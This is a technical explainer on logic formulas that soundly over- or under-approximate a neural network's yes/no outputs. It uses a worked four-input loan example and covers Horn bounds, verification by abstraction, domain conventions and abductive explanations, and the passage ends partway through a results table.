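# Logic formulas that over-count or under-count a neural network's true outputs: how one-sided guarantees are stated, built and checked

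## What it means for a formula to over-count or under-count

A neural network computes its output through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers (the weights), adds the products and applies a function, such as a threshold, to the sum. Training sets the weights. Even in a small network, it is hard to tell from the weights which inputs lead to which output. Since the late 1980s, researchers have therefore extracted logic formulas and if-then rules from trained networks. A formula such as "a or (b and c)" is short enough to read, and a computer program can reason about it.

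A formula much simpler than the network will usually disagree with it on some inputs. A formula over-counts if it is true on every input where the network's output is yes, and perhaps on a few more. It under-counts if it is true only on inputs where the output is yes, though perhaps not on all of them. So if an over-counting formula is false, the network's output must be no, and if an under-counting formula is true, the output must be yes.

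### Yes/no outputs and true sets

A network usually outputs one or more numerical scores, which must be turned into a yes or a no by some convention. With a single score, the convention is a threshold. For example, the output is yes when the score is at least 2. With one score per class, the output is yes for class c when its score is at least as high as every other. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a parking task with two inputs, the coordinates of a point in a 2 × 2 square, and four scores, y1 to y4, one for each parking lot. The network's output is "lot 1" when y1 − y2, y1 − y3 and y1 − y4 are all zero or more.

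Under this convention, a point where y1 and y2 tie for the highest score counts for both classes. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, allows such double outputs and considers them very unlikely in practice, while Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, exclude them by definition. Even if ties are rare, a single one can falsify a claim about every input, so anyone making such a claim has to decide beforehand how to treat them.

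The input domain D is the set of inputs that a claim is about. It may contain every possible input or only a region of interest, and a formula's guarantee can hold on one domain but fail on a larger one. The network's true set is the set of inputs in D for which it outputs yes. Zhang and colleagues call this the restricted preimage.

A propositional formula combines variables, each either true or false, with "and", "or" and "not". "P and Q" is true when both parts are true, "P or Q" when at least one is, and "not P" when P is false. The values of the variables determine whether the formula is true, so a formula also has a true set, which is the set of inputs in D that make it true. When the inputs are 0 or 1, 1 means true and 0 means false. Lehmann, Bader and Hitzler's *Extracting Reduced Logic Programs from Artificial Neural Networks* treats each input and output node of a threshold network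 as a variable that is true when the node's activation is above a threshold. For real-valued inputs such as a patient's age, inequalities like "age ≥ 50" replace the variables, and the definitions below stay the same.

### The three definitions

N(x) means that the network outputs "yes" on input x, and F(x) means that the formula is true on x. The definitions use the implication P ⇒ Q ("if P then Q"), which in logic is false only when P is true and Q is false.

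- F is an exact formula when N(x) and F(x) have the same truth value for every x in D. The two true sets are equal.
- F is an over-approximation when N(x) ⇒ F(x) for every x in D. The network's true set lies inside the formula's.
- F is an under-approximation when F(x) ⇒ N(x) for every x in D. The formula's true set lies inside the network's.

An input in D where the implication fails is a counterexample, and one is enough to refute the claim. For an over-approximation, a counterexample is an input where the network outputs yes and the formula is false, so an input where the network outputs no can never be one.

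Zhang and colleagues define the two approximations by the same pair of implications. Labbaf and colleagues call a formula a "classification rule" if it holds exactly when the network assigns the class, and a "space explanation" if its truth implies the class, which makes it an under-approximation. They note that every classification rule is also a space explanation. An exact formula is also an over-approximation, so it satisfies all three definitions. Bertrand Meyer, a software engineer writing in Communications of the ACM, makes the same point about program analysis, where "approximation" means possible approximation and the approximating set may, with luck, be exactly right.

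A formula can be an over-approximation even if nobody has proved that it is one. It is a sound over-approximation once someone has proved the implication for every input in D, including inputs nobody has tested.

An under-approximation determines the network's output only when it is true, in which case the output is yes. An over-approximation determines the output only when it is false, in which case the output is no. Wurm writes rules in which a condition on the input implies a condition on the output. In that format, an under-approximation F is the rule "if F, then yes", and an over-approximation F is the rule "if not F, then no".

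### An example with sixteen inputs

One example is a network made of a single threshold unit with four inputs a, b, c and d, each 0 or 1. It outputs yes when 2a + b + c − d ≥ 2. The domain D contains all 16 input combinations.

| a b c d | Score | Network | a or (b and c) | a and (b or c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 0 | 0 | no | false | false |
| 0 0 0 1 | −1 | no | false | false |
| 0 0 1 0 | 1 | no | false | false |
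| 0 0 1 1 | 0 | no | false | false |
| 0 1 0 0 | 1 | no | false | false |
| 0 1 0 1 | 0 | no | false | false |
| 0 1 1 0 | 2 | yes | true | false |
| 0 1 1 1 | 1 | no | true | false |
| 1 0 0 0 | 2 | yes | true | false |
| 1 0 0 1 | 1 | no | true | false |
| 1 0 1 0 | 3 | yes | true | true |
| 1 0 1 1 | 2 | yes | true | true |
| 1 1 0 0 | 3 | yes | true | true |
| 1 1 0 1 | 2 | yes | true | true |
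| 1 1 1 0 | 4 | yes | true | true |
| 1 1 1 1 | 3 | yes | true | true |

The network outputs true on 8 inputs. The formula "a or (b and c)" is true on those 8 and on two more, 0111 and 1001, for a total of 10, so it is an over-approximation. The formula "a and (b or c)" is true on 6 inputs, all of them among the network's 8, so it is an under-approximation. It leaves out 0110 and 1000.

Both formulas come from fixing d. Since d can only lower the score, setting it to 0 gives a score that is never too low. The condition becomes 2a + b + c ≥ 2, which holds exactly when "a or (b and c)" is true. Setting d to 1 gives a score that is never too high, and the condition becomes 2a + b + c − 1 ≥ 2, which holds exactly when "a and (b or c)" is true. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) applies the first idea to whole networks. It replaces a network with a smaller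 one whose score is at least as high on every input, so any upper limit on the smaller network's score also holds for the original's.

With only 16 inputs, it is also practical to build an exact formula. Lehmann and colleagues describe a naive method, called full exploration, that runs the network on every input and, for each one where an output is true, writes a clause that fixes every variable. Here that gives eight clauses of four conditions each, which simplify to "(a and (b or c or not d)) or (b and c and not d)". Unlike the two one-sided formulas, the exact formula needs d. The one-sided formulas are both true on 6 inputs and both false on 6, so together they determine the output for 12 of the 16. The four undecided inputs are those where 2a + b + c equals 2 and the output depends on d.

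### Negation swaps the directions

"If N then F" is equivalent to "if not F then not N", so when F over-approximates the set of inputs on which the network outputs yes, "not F" under-approximates the set on which it outputs no. This is because taking complements within D reverses an inclusion.

In the example, "not (a or (b and c))" is true on 6 inputs, and the network outputs no on all of them. It leaves out two of the network's eight no-inputs, 0111 and 1001, which the original formula wrongly added. "Not (a and (b or c))" is true on 10 inputs, which are all eight no-inputs and two yes-inputs, 0110 and 1000.

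A method that produces only under-approximations can still over-approximate the inputs for which the network answers "yes", by under-approximating the "no" inputs and negating the result. With several classes, "no" has to mean "class c does not win". If ties count as wins, "some other class wins" also includes inputs where class c ties for first, so its complement wrongly leaves them out. Readers also need to know which set an "over-approximation" refers to, because negating an over-approximation of "high risk" gives an under-approximation of "not high risk".

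### Precision, recall and errors in both directions

If a formula is treated as a prediction of the network's output, its recall is the share of the network's true set on which the formula is true, and its precision is the share of the formula's true set on which the network outputs yes. As long as neither true set is empty, an over-approximation is a formula with recall 1 over the whole domain, and an under-approximation is a formula with precision 1 over the whole domain. In the example, "a or (b and c)" has recall 8/8 and precision 8/10, while "a and (b or c)" has precision 6/6 and recall 6/8. The equivalence does not hold for a sample of inputs, because a formula with recall 1 on a thousand tested inputs may still have a counterexample among the untested ones. Both measures compare the formula with the network, not with the real world, so if a heart-attack classifier overlooks a patient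 at risk, a formula with recall 1 against that classifier may overlook the same patient.

Negating a formula swaps precision and recall, so recall 1 for yes is the same as precision 1 for no. Meyer traces much of the confusion in this area to the terms "true positive" and "false negative". Switching from yes to no swaps "positive" and "negative", but "true" and "false", which mean "matches reality" and "does not match", stay the same. For example, input 1001 is a false positive of "a or (b and c)" as a prediction of yes and a false negative of its negation as a prediction of no.

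The formula "a" by itself is true on 8 inputs, the same number as the network, but it leaves out 0110 and wrongly includes 1001, so its precision and recall are both 7/8. It is a two-sided approximation, a formula that may err in either direction, so neither a true nor a false result guarantees anything about the network's output. The usual measure for such formulas is fidelity, the share of tested inputs on which formula and network agree. On all 16 inputs, "a" has a fidelity of 14/16, the same as both one-sided formulas, even though only the one-sided formulas support a guarantee.

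A formula is rarely one-sided by accident. Of the 65,536 ways to assign true or false to 16 inputs, 256 over-approximate the network and 256 under-approximate it. The exact assignment is in both groups, so the remaining 65,025 err in both directions. Most extraction methods don't try to avoid such two-sided errors. Labbaf and colleagues object to sample-based explanation methods because the network's behaviour away from the samples remains unknown. Wurm adds that "fidelity" in the rule-extraction literature often means agreement with the training data rather than with the network, which makes reported figures even harder to interpret.

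*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) holds that rules extracted after training have an "irreducible fidelity gap", unlike its own networks, which can be read directly as formulas under certain conditions on their units. This is a fair description of common practice but too strong as a general statement, since full exploration works on a trained network and leaves no gap. The obstacle to full exploration is the number of inputs.

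### Opposite uses of the word "sound"

In logic, a proof system is sound when everything provable in it is true. Program analysis, the automatic checking of software, borrowed the word but uses it in more than one way. Smaragdakis (2016) observes in *From Soundiness to Soundness* that calling a dynamic analysis (one that runs the program) sound typically means that it warns only of true bugs, whereas a sound static analysis (one that examines the code without running it) catches all bugs. Relative to the set of real bugs, the warnings under-count in the dynamic case and over-count in the static case.

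*The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations* uses "sound" in both senses within a few lines. It first explains soundness as listing all possible bugs, then describes sound techniques as those "that only produce correct results". The two descriptions are compatible because the results are assurances that a bug is absent, and if every such assurance is correct, no bug is missing from the list. Readers have to apply the complement rule themselves to see this.

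Meyer concludes that soundness depends on which cases one decides are desirable. Suppose an analysis wrongly classifies working code as dead, meaning it can never run. In a compiler that deletes dead code, the analysis is unsound because the compiler will remove code the program needs. In a style checker, the same mistake is a false alarm, and the analysis is merely incomplete.

Work on neural networks also uses these terms inconsistently, and some authors approximate outputs while others approximate inputs. In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), "approximate" techniques over-approximate the network's behaviour, so a proof is conclusive but a failed proof leaves the question open. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls an abstraction sound for a property when proving the property for the abstraction also proves it for the network. In *Abstract Neural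 Networks* (2020), a simplified network over-approximates the original when its set of possible outputs contains the original's output. Zhang and colleagues approximate sets of inputs instead, and use "soundly" for both over-approximation and under-approximation. Labbaf and colleagues use soundness to describe formulas that only under-count.

In the four-input network, one over-approximation of the score gives both an under-approximation and an over-approximation of the true set. If we ignore the value of d and keep only the range of its term, from −1 to 0, the score lies between 2a + b + c − 1 and 2a + b + c. This interval over-approximates the score because it contains the real score on every input. The output must be yes where the lower end reaches 2, which happens on the 6 inputs that satisfy "a and (b or c)". The output may be yes where the upper end reaches 2, which happens on the 10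 inputs that satisfy "a or (b and c)". All three approximations can be called "sound", so distinguishing them requires naming both the set being approximated and the direction.

### Formulas that are sound and useless

It is easy to write a formula that is sound in one direction. The formula "a or not a" is true on all 16 inputs, so it over-approximates every network on those inputs, and the proof does not involve the weights. The formula "a and not a" is never true, so it under-approximates every network, because there is no input where the formula is true and the network's output is false. Such formulas are vacuous, meaning sound but uninformative. Meyer gives the example of a bank that stops all fraud by rejecting every transaction.

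Near-vacuous formulas are harder to spot, since they can be long and specific. Labbaf and colleagues start from one data point and use a solver to enlarge it into a region where the classification provably stays the same. In one of the five settings they tested, the method enlarged nothing, so every explanation still fixed each feature at its original value. On images of handwritten digits, these formulas contained 927 inequalities and equations on average, and each covered a single image. In the four-input example, "a or b or c" is a sound over-approximation that is true on 14 of the 16 inputs, ruling out only 0000 and 0001.

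## Choosing which error to rule out

Whether a formula should over-count or under-count depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. Suppose a lender uses the network from the four-input example to decide on loans, and yes means approval. Input a means that the applicant has a steady income, b that they have savings, c that someone guarantees the loan, and d that they recently missed a payment.

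### What follows from each kind of formula

The network refuses any applicant for whom an over-approximation is false and approves any applicant for whom an under-approximation is true. An over-approximation is also true for every approved applicant, so any property it implies holds for all of them. For example, the over-approximation "a or (b and c)" implies "a or b", so every approved applicant has a steady income or savings.

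An under-approximation can refute such a claim. The under-approximation "a and (b or c)" is true on 1010, an applicant without savings, so the network approves that applicant. Therefore, not everyone approved has savings.

| Finding | If the formula is an over-approximation | If the formula is an under-approximation |
|---|---|---|
| It is true on an input | nothing follows | the network outputs yes |
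| It is false on an input | the network outputs no | nothing follows |
| It implies a property | every yes-input has the property | nothing follows |
| It does not imply a property | nothing follows | some yes-input lacks the property |

In the cells where nothing follows, a property can hold for the network but not for the approximation, or the reverse. The over-approximation "a or (b and c)" does not imply "d implies a", because it is true on 0111, an applicant with a missed payment and no steady income. But the network refuses that applicant, and everyone it approves despite a missed payment has a steady income. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* calls such an input a spurious counterexample and uses it to make the approximation more accurate. The under-approximation "a and (b or c)" implies "a", but the network approves 0110, an applicant with no steady income.

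### Decisions that need a particular direction

Proving that a controller never takes an unsafe action outside some region requires an over-approximation of the inputs on which it takes that action. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network that steers an object with a position and a velocity. Each time step adds the velocity plus half the network's output to the position, and the whole output to the velocity. An obstacle covers positions from 4.5 to 5.0 at velocities from −0.25 to 0.25. The method computes a set that provably contains every state from which the network would steer the object into the obstacle one step later. Some states in the set may be harmless, and avoiding them only restricts the object's movement, but if the set left out a dangerous state, the object could hit the obstacle. Applying the method again,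 with this set in place of the obstacle, gives the states to avoid two steps ahead.

Kotha and colleagues also over-approximate the set of inputs that a classifier fails to flag as unfamiliar. If the over-approximation stays close to the training data, the classifier flags every input farther away.

A lender that promises approval needs an under-approximation. If it publishes "a and (b or c)" as its conditions, everyone who meets them will get a loan. Applicants 0110 and 1000 will also get one, although the promise does not cover them. If the lender published "a or (b and c)" instead, it would promise loans to 0111 and 1001 and then have to refuse them. An auditor who wants to review every possible approval needs an over-approximation, because selecting files by "a and (b or c)" would miss 0110 and 1000.

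Claims about a minimum share of inputs also need an under-approximation. In the parking task, Zhang and colleagues ask whether the network assigns at least 90% of the first lot's area to lot 1. An under-approximation that covers 90% of the area proves that it does, but an over-approximation of the same size does not, because it may include points that the network assigns to another lot.

One computation can sometimes give both one-sided guarantees, as with the range of scores in the four-input example. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) does this for larger networks, using linear bounds on their scores.

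Other tasks, such as estimating probabilities, need neither guarantee, and a formula that is wrong in both directions may be good enough if it is rarely wrong. *Lower Bounds for Approximate Knowledge Compilation*, by de Colnet and Mengel, distinguishes two ways to limit the error. A "weak" approximation limits the probability that the formula and the network disagree on a random input. A "strong" one limits that probability divided by the probability of a yes. The formula "a" disagrees with the loan network on 2 of 16 inputs, an error of 1/8 on the weak measure and 1/4 on the strong one. The strong measure matters when yes is rare, because a formula that is never true then has a tiny error on the weak measure even though it misses every yes. Neither limit guarantees that the formula is right for an individual applicant.

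### Three replies from two Horn bounds

*Knowledge Compilation Using Horn Approximations* (Selman and Kautz, 1991) introduced a scheme that uses an over-approximation and an under-approximation together, and *Knowledge Compilation and Theory Approximation* (Kautz and Selman, 1996) describes it in full. The scheme starts from a theory, a set of formulas that a program consults to check whether a given statement follows from them. An exact answer can take time exponential in the size of the theory, so the program prepares two approximations in advance, using a simpler class of formulas. The over-approximation is called the upper bound, and the under-approximation is called the lower bound. The lower bound is the logically stronger of the two because it is true on fewer inputs.

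Their simpler class consists of Horn formulas. A literal is a variable or its negation, and a clause joins literals with "or". A Horn clause has at most one literal without a "not", and a Horn formula joins Horn clauses with "and". For example, the Horn clause "not p or not q or r" means "if p and q, then r". The clause "b or c" is not Horn, and no Horn formula is equivalent to it. Checking whether a clause follows from a Horn formula takes time proportional to their combined length.

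The program handles a query in this order:

1. If the upper bound implies the query, it replies "yes".
2. If the lower bound does not imply the query, it replies "no".
3. Otherwise it replies "don't know", or runs a slower exact method on the original theory.

For the loan network, the exact formula serves as the theory. The best Horn upper bound is "d implies a", which is true on 12 inputs. One of the best Horn lower bounds is "a and (d implies b)", which is true on 6.

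| Query about all approved applicants | Does the upper bound imply it? | Does the lower bound imply it? | Reply | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d implies a | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| b | no | no, fails on 1000 | no | no |
| d implies (b or c) | no, fails on 1001 | yes | don't know | yes |
| a or d | no, fails on 0000 | yes | don't know | no, fails on 0110 |

Every query that gets "don't know" contains a clause with two unnegated variables, so it is not Horn. The least upper bound is enough to answer Horn queries, because it implies every Horn clause that the theory implies. If it does not imply a Horn query, the theory doesn't either, and the answer is "no".

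Kautz and Selman tested the idea on hard random theories with 75 to 200 variables, using even simpler bounds that only list literals that must all be true. These bounds settled between 66% and 88% of queries with two or three literals. On the 200-variable theories, 1,000 two-literal queries took 55 seconds when an exact solver handled only what the bounds left open, and 12,962 seconds without the bounds. Preparing the bounds took about 65 minutes. Schachte, Søndergaard and colleagues (2010), in *Information loss in knowledge compilation*, caution that such theories are unusual because nearly half have no satisfying input and the rest typically have few. The 66% to 88% range is therefore weak evidence about a network that outputs yes on half its domain.

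### Finding the Horn bounds

The upper bound in the example comes from a property of Horn formulas that Kautz, Kearns and Selman (1994), in *Horn Approximations of Empirical Data*, trace to a 1943 result by McKinsey. A set of inputs is the true set of some Horn formula if and only if it contains the bitwise AND of any two of its members, which has a 1 exactly where both members do. To see why a Horn formula's true set has this property, suppose two inputs satisfy "if p and q, then r". If p and q are both 1 in the inputs' AND, they are 1 in both inputs, so r is 1 in both inputs and therefore in the AND.

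The network's true set lacks the property, and adding the missing results gives the least Horn upper bound:

- 0110 AND 1000 = 0000
- 0110 AND 1010 = 0010
- 0110 AND 1100 = 0100
- 1011 AND 1101 = 1001

With these four, the set has 12 inputs, and further ANDs add nothing. The four inputs outside the set, 0001, 0011, 0101 and 0111, are exactly those with d = 1 and a = 0, so the formula is "d implies a". Any Horn over-approximation must be true on all 12 inputs, so this tightest bound is unique up to equivalence. It is looser than "a or (b and c)", which is true on 10 inputs but has no Horn equivalent.

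The calculation needs the whole true set, or at least the five yes-inputs 1111, 1110, 1101, 1011 and 0110. Repeated ANDs of these five generate all 12, and none of the five is the AND of other members. If a sample of yes-inputs lacks any of the five, a Horn formula fitted to it in this way will miss that input.

The lower bounds can be built from the exact formula written as clauses, "(a or b) and (a or c) and (a or not d) and (b or c or not d)". Only "a or not d" is Horn. Each of the other three clauses has two unnegated variables, and deleting either one leaves a Horn clause that is harder to satisfy. The eight possible combinations of deletions are all Horn under-approximations. Keeping a in both "a or b" and "a or c" gives "a and (d implies b)" or "a and (d implies c)", depending on whether b or c is kept in the last clause. Each is true on 6 inputs. Keeping b and c in the first two clauses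 instead gives "b and c and (d implies a)", which is true only on 0110, 1110 and 1111. The remaining combinations add no yes-inputs to these.

All three formulas are greatest lower bounds, because none can accept another input and remain a Horn under-approximation. For instance, the two larger bounds cannot be merged, because one accepts 1101 and the other accepts 1011. A Horn formula that accepts both must also accept their bitwise AND, 1001, which the network rejects.

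Schachte and Søndergaard explain in *Boolean Approximation Revisited* why the best over-approximation is unique but the best under-approximation need not be. If a class of formulas contains "always true" and joining its members with "and" always gives another member, then joining all the over-approximations in the class with "and" gives the best one. Horn formulas meet this condition. A unique best under-approximation would require the same kind of condition for "or", but joining two Horn formulas with "or" can give a formula that is not Horn.

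Kautz and Selman prove that joining all the greatest lower bounds with "or" gives back the original theory. In the example, the two larger bounds together cover 7 yes-inputs, and "b and c and (d implies a)" adds 0110. A program that checked all three bounds would never reply "don't know", because every false claim about the yes-inputs fails for at least one of the bounds. But some theories have exponentially many greatest lower bounds, and a program that uses only one may pick one that covers few yes-inputs. Schachte and colleagues cite a function of n variables for which one such bound is true on a single input and another is true on 2ⁿ⁻³ inputs, which is 131,072 when n is 20.

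The upper bound can also be useless. A threshold unit that outputs yes when at least n − 1 of its n inputs are 1 has n + 1 yes-inputs. ANDs of these inputs produce every possible input, so the unit's least Horn upper bound is "always true". With four inputs, the unit accepts 5 inputs and the bound accepts all 16. Schachte and colleagues also study the mirror-image class, in which each clause has at most one *negated* variable. This class can express the threshold unit exactly, and the four clauses above show that it can express the loan network exactly too. The four inputs that "d implies a" wrongly adds therefore come from the choice of formula class. Every clause with three literals belongs to at least one of the two classes, so the best upper bounds from both classes together decide every query built from such clauses, without a lower bound.

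Upper bounds can also be much longer than the original formula. Kautz and Selman describe a theory with four clauses whose least Horn upper bound needs eight clauses, and extending the pattern makes the bound grow exponentially. Their method for lower bounds never produces a formula longer than the original.

### Combining formulas

Joining over-approximations of two conditions with "and" gives an over-approximation of both conditions together, because any input that meets both makes both formulas true. Joining them with "or" gives an over-approximation of the condition that at least one holds, and the same rules apply to under-approximations. Negating an over-approximation gives an under-approximation of the negated condition, and vice versa. Since "P implies Q" means "not P or Q", over-approximating it requires an under-approximation of P and an over-approximation of Q.

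Combining formulas that approximate the same network can give a tighter bound. The over-approximation "a or (b and c)" is true on 10 inputs, and "d implies a" is true on 12. Joining them with "and" gives a formula that is true on 9, because "d implies a" excludes 0111. Under-approximations can be tightened with "or". The two Horn bounds are each true on six inputs, and together they cover seven.

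Combining formulas in a way that preserves the direction of the guarantee may still produce a formula outside the simple class. *A proof-theoretic approach to abstract interpretation* (2026) considers inequalities of the form ±x ± y ≥ c over the integers. Negating one gives another inequality of the same form, but no single inequality of this form is equivalent to the conjunction "x + y ≥ 0 and x − y ≥ 0".

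### Replacing hidden units

The combination rules also apply inside a network. Suppose a larger network has two hidden units, h1 and h2, between its inputs and its output, and outputs yes when "h1 and not h2" holds. Let h1 be the loan unit, and let h2 be true when at least two of b, c and d are 1. The larger network then outputs yes only on 1000, 1010 and 1100.

Turning h1 on can only help the output become yes, while turning h2 on can only prevent it, so an over-approximation of the output needs an over-approximation of h1 and an under-approximation of h2. For h2, "b or c" is an over-approximation and "b and c" is an under-approximation.

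| Formula for h1 | Formula for h2 | Resulting formula | True on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a or (b and c), over | b and c, under | a and not (b and c) | 6 inputs | over-approximation |
| a or (b and c), over | b or c, over | a and not b and not c | 2 inputs | errs both ways |
| a and (d implies b), under | b or c, over | a and not b and not c and not d | 1 input | under-approximation |

Over-approximating both units misses 1010 and 1100 and wrongly adds 1001, even though each formula is sound for its unit. Choosing the right direction for each unit can still give a useless result. For example, using "a and (b or c)" for h1 and "b or c" for h2 gives a sound under-approximation that is never true.

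The method works because the output is monotone in each unit, so raising a unit's value can move the output in only one direction. Suppose instead that the output were yes when exactly one of h1 and h2 is true. Turning h1 on would then change the output to yes if h2 is off and to no if h2 is on, so a single one-sided formula for h1 would not be enough in general. One can instead write the condition as "(h1 and not h2) or (h2 and not h1)" and treat each occurrence of a unit separately. To over-approximate the condition, one over-approximates the plain occurrences and under-approximates the negated ones.

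*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* does something similar for units with numerical values. It splits each hidden unit into as many as four copies, according to the signs of its outgoing weights and whether the units it feeds raise or lower the output. Raising the value of an "inc" copy can only raise the output, and raising the value of a "dec" copy can only lower it. The split network computes the same output as the original, so the approximation begins only when the method merges copies of the same kind. *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) adds a step that replaces an "inc" unit with a constant upper bound on its value, or a "dec" unit with a constant lower bound. Either replacement can only raise the output, just as fixing d at 0 can only raise the loan network's score.

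## Fixing the inputs the claim covers

Each one-sided formula for the loan network is exact on half of the network's inputs. Setting d to 0 gives "a or (b and c)", which agrees with the network on every applicant without a missed payment. Setting d to 1 gives "a and (b or c)", which agrees with the network on every applicant with a missed payment. A claim about a formula therefore needs to specify which inputs it covers, as well as whether the formula over-counts or under-counts.

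| Domain D | Inputs in D | Network outputs yes | a or (b and c) | a and (b or c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all inputs | 16 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| d = 0 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| d = 1 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| exactly one of a, b, c is 1 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The last row assumes an application form that requires people to name exactly one kind of backing: an income, savings or a guarantor. In this domain, the network approves only 1000. The over-approximation also accepts 1001, while the under-approximation accepts nobody, so it has become vacuous. The formula "not b and not c and not d" is exact here, because anyone who names neither savings nor a guarantor must have named an income. Over all 16 inputs, the formula is true only on 0000 and 1000. It errs in both directions, wrongly accepting 0000 and missing seven of the eight approvals.

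### Two conventions for inputs outside D

The definitions so far cover only inputs in D, so an input outside D cannot be a counterexample. Zhang and colleagues instead define the restricted preimage by the condition "N(x) and x is in D", and their implications range over all inputs. An input outside D then counts as a no, even if the network outputs yes on it.

With D(x) for "x is in D", the conventions compare as follows:

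- An over-approximation of the restricted preimage satisfies (N(x) and D(x)) ⇒ F(x) for every x. Outside D, the left side is false, so the implication holds automatically. Inside D, it becomes N(x) ⇒ F(x), so both conventions make the same claim.
- An under-approximation of the restricted preimage satisfies F(x) ⇒ (N(x) and D(x)) for every x. Inside D, this becomes F(x) ⇒ N(x). Outside D, the right side is false, so F(x) must be false too. The formula therefore has to imply D as well.

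If D is the set of inputs with d = 0, the formula "a or (b and c)" is exact relative to D. It does not under-approximate the restricted preimage, because it is also true on five inputs with d = 1. Adding the condition for D gives "not d and (a or (b and c))", which is exact under both conventions. Zhang and colleagues would only have to add two inequalities per input feature, because their D is a box.

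The choice also affects negation. Under the restricted-preimage convention, negating an over-approximation gives an under-approximation of the inputs that either lie outside D or get a no from the network. Adding "and D" to the negated formula limits it to the no-inputs in the domain.

### Moving a guarantee to another domain

A guarantee that N(x) ⇒ F(x) for every x in D also holds on every subset of D. The same is true of guarantees for under-approximations and exact formulas, except that under the restricted-preimage convention, an under-approximating formula must also imply that x is in the subset.

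A formula can stay sound on a smaller domain but become less informative. Across all 16 inputs, "a or (b and c)" accepts ten, of which eight are approvals. Across only the inputs where applicants name exactly one kind of backing, it accepts two, of which one is an approval, and the under-approximation accepts no inputs.

Guarantees do not pass to larger domains. On the inputs with d = 1, "a and (b or c)" is exact and therefore an over-approximation, but on all 16 inputs it misses 0110 and 1000. To use a formula F beyond the domain of its proof, one has to write the domain into it:

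- If F under-approximates the network on D, "D and F" under-approximates it everywhere. When this formula is true, the input is in D and F is true on it, so the network outputs yes.
- If F over-approximates the network on D, "not D or F" over-approximates it everywhere. When the network outputs yes, the input is either outside D, which makes "not D" true, or inside D, where F is true.

In the domain with one kind of backing, F can be the exact formula "not b and not c and not d". "D and F" is then true only on 1000, one of the network's eight approvals. "Not D or F" is true on 11 inputs: the eight approvals and 0000, 0001 and 0111. Tightening either formula requires knowing something about the network outside D. An under-approximation that accepted an input outside D would be wrong for any network that agrees with this one on D but outputs no on that input.

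Guarantees on several domains combine into one guarantee on their union. If F1 is sound on D1 and F2 is sound in the same direction on D2, then "(D1 and F1) or (D2 and F2)" is sound in that direction on the union of D1 and D2. Joining the two halves of the loan example gives "(not d and (a or (b and c))) or (d and a and (b or c))". This formula is true on 5 + 3 = 8 inputs and exact on all 16.

### Abductive explanations

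Much of the research on impossible inputs concerns explanations of single decisions. An abductive explanation, also called a "sufficient reason" or "prime-implicant explanation", is a set of the input's feature values that guarantees the same decision for every input in D that has those values. Removing any value from the set would lose the guarantee. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) defines a prime implicant of a formula as a conjunction that implies the formula, while no weaker conjunction does.

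When the claim covers all 16 inputs, the approval of 1000 has one abductive explanation, "a and not d". The approval of 1110 has four: "a and b", "a and c", "a and not d", and "b and c and not d". Each of these under-approximates the network, and joining the four with "or" gives an exact formula.

For numerical features, an explanation that repeats the input's own values can be very narrow. Darwiche describes a decision tree that splits age and body mass index (BMI) into intervals and returns yes for a person aged 42 with a BMI of 28. If the explanation may use only the intervals containing that person's values, the reason is "age at least 40 and BMI from 27 to under 30". If it may also use unions of intervals, the reason becomes "age at least 18 and BMI at least 27, or age at least 40 and BMI at least 25", which covers many more people.

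*Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) finds an explanation by starting from the complete input and trying to remove one feature value at a time. It removes the value if a solver finds that the remaining values, together with constraints that describe D and the network, still imply the decision, and keeps it otherwise. For neural networks, the constraints that describe D are a lower and an upper bound on each feature, as in *Slice and Explain* (2026).

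With a fixed number of features, this procedure always has a valid starting point, because the complete input determines the decision. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, point out that this need not hold for texts and molecules. If an explanation is a piece of text, even the complete review "great" does not guarantee a positive rating, since "not great" contains it. Nine of the ten datasets they tested include such conflicts. In a dataset of enzymes, only 2.2% of the examples are contained in an example with another label, but removing all conflicts would require relabelling 82% of the dataset.

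### Impossible inputs and shorter explanations

Some combinations of feature values never occur. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, treat a classifier as undefined on these inputs, so a reason must guarantee the decision only on inputs that can occur. They prove that these reasons are exactly the prime implicants of "if D then N". This matches the convention relative to D, because a conjunction implies "if D then N" when it and D together imply N.

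They compare this with the restricted preimage, "D and N", which they find produces the longest reasons. Their example is a decision tree trained on three quarters of 6,945 head-injury cases. Twenty-five yes/no variables encode age group, pupils, and eye, motor and verbal categories, with exactly one variable true for each feature. For one patient, "if D then N" gives a reason with three conditions, which fix the age group, motor category and pupil category. "D and N" gives a single reason that has to fix all 25 variables, because it must also guarantee that the input obeys the encoding.

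Constraining the inputs to D never forces an explanation to be longer, because feature values that guarantee a decision on all inputs also guarantee it on D. Some of these values may be unnecessary on D, and removing those leaves an explanation contained in the original one. For example, when d is always 0, "a and not d" shrinks to "a". If one feature being true forces n − 1 others to be true, an explanation with n conditions can shrink to one.

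The result guarantees that an explanation of equal or shorter length exists, but an algorithm may return a longer one. For applicant 1000 in the domain with one kind of backing, trying to remove values in the order d, c, b, a gives "a and not d". In the order a, b, c, d, the program drops a first, because "not b and not c" implies a in D, and ends with "not b and not c and not d". This second explanation is one condition longer than the only explanation on all 16 inputs.

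Constraints can also increase the number of explanations. For a finished game of noughts and crosses, Gorji and Rubin found 8 reasons without constraints, 11 once no square could hold both symbols, and 46 once the board had to result from alternating moves.

Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, extended the approach to larger classifiers, including binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations take only two values. They extracted the constraints automatically from training data as rules such as "if relationship is husband, then status is married". For the binarized networks, the average size of the smallest abductive explanation fell on all four datasets they report in detail:

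| Dataset | Features | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 65 | 7.51 | 3.00 |
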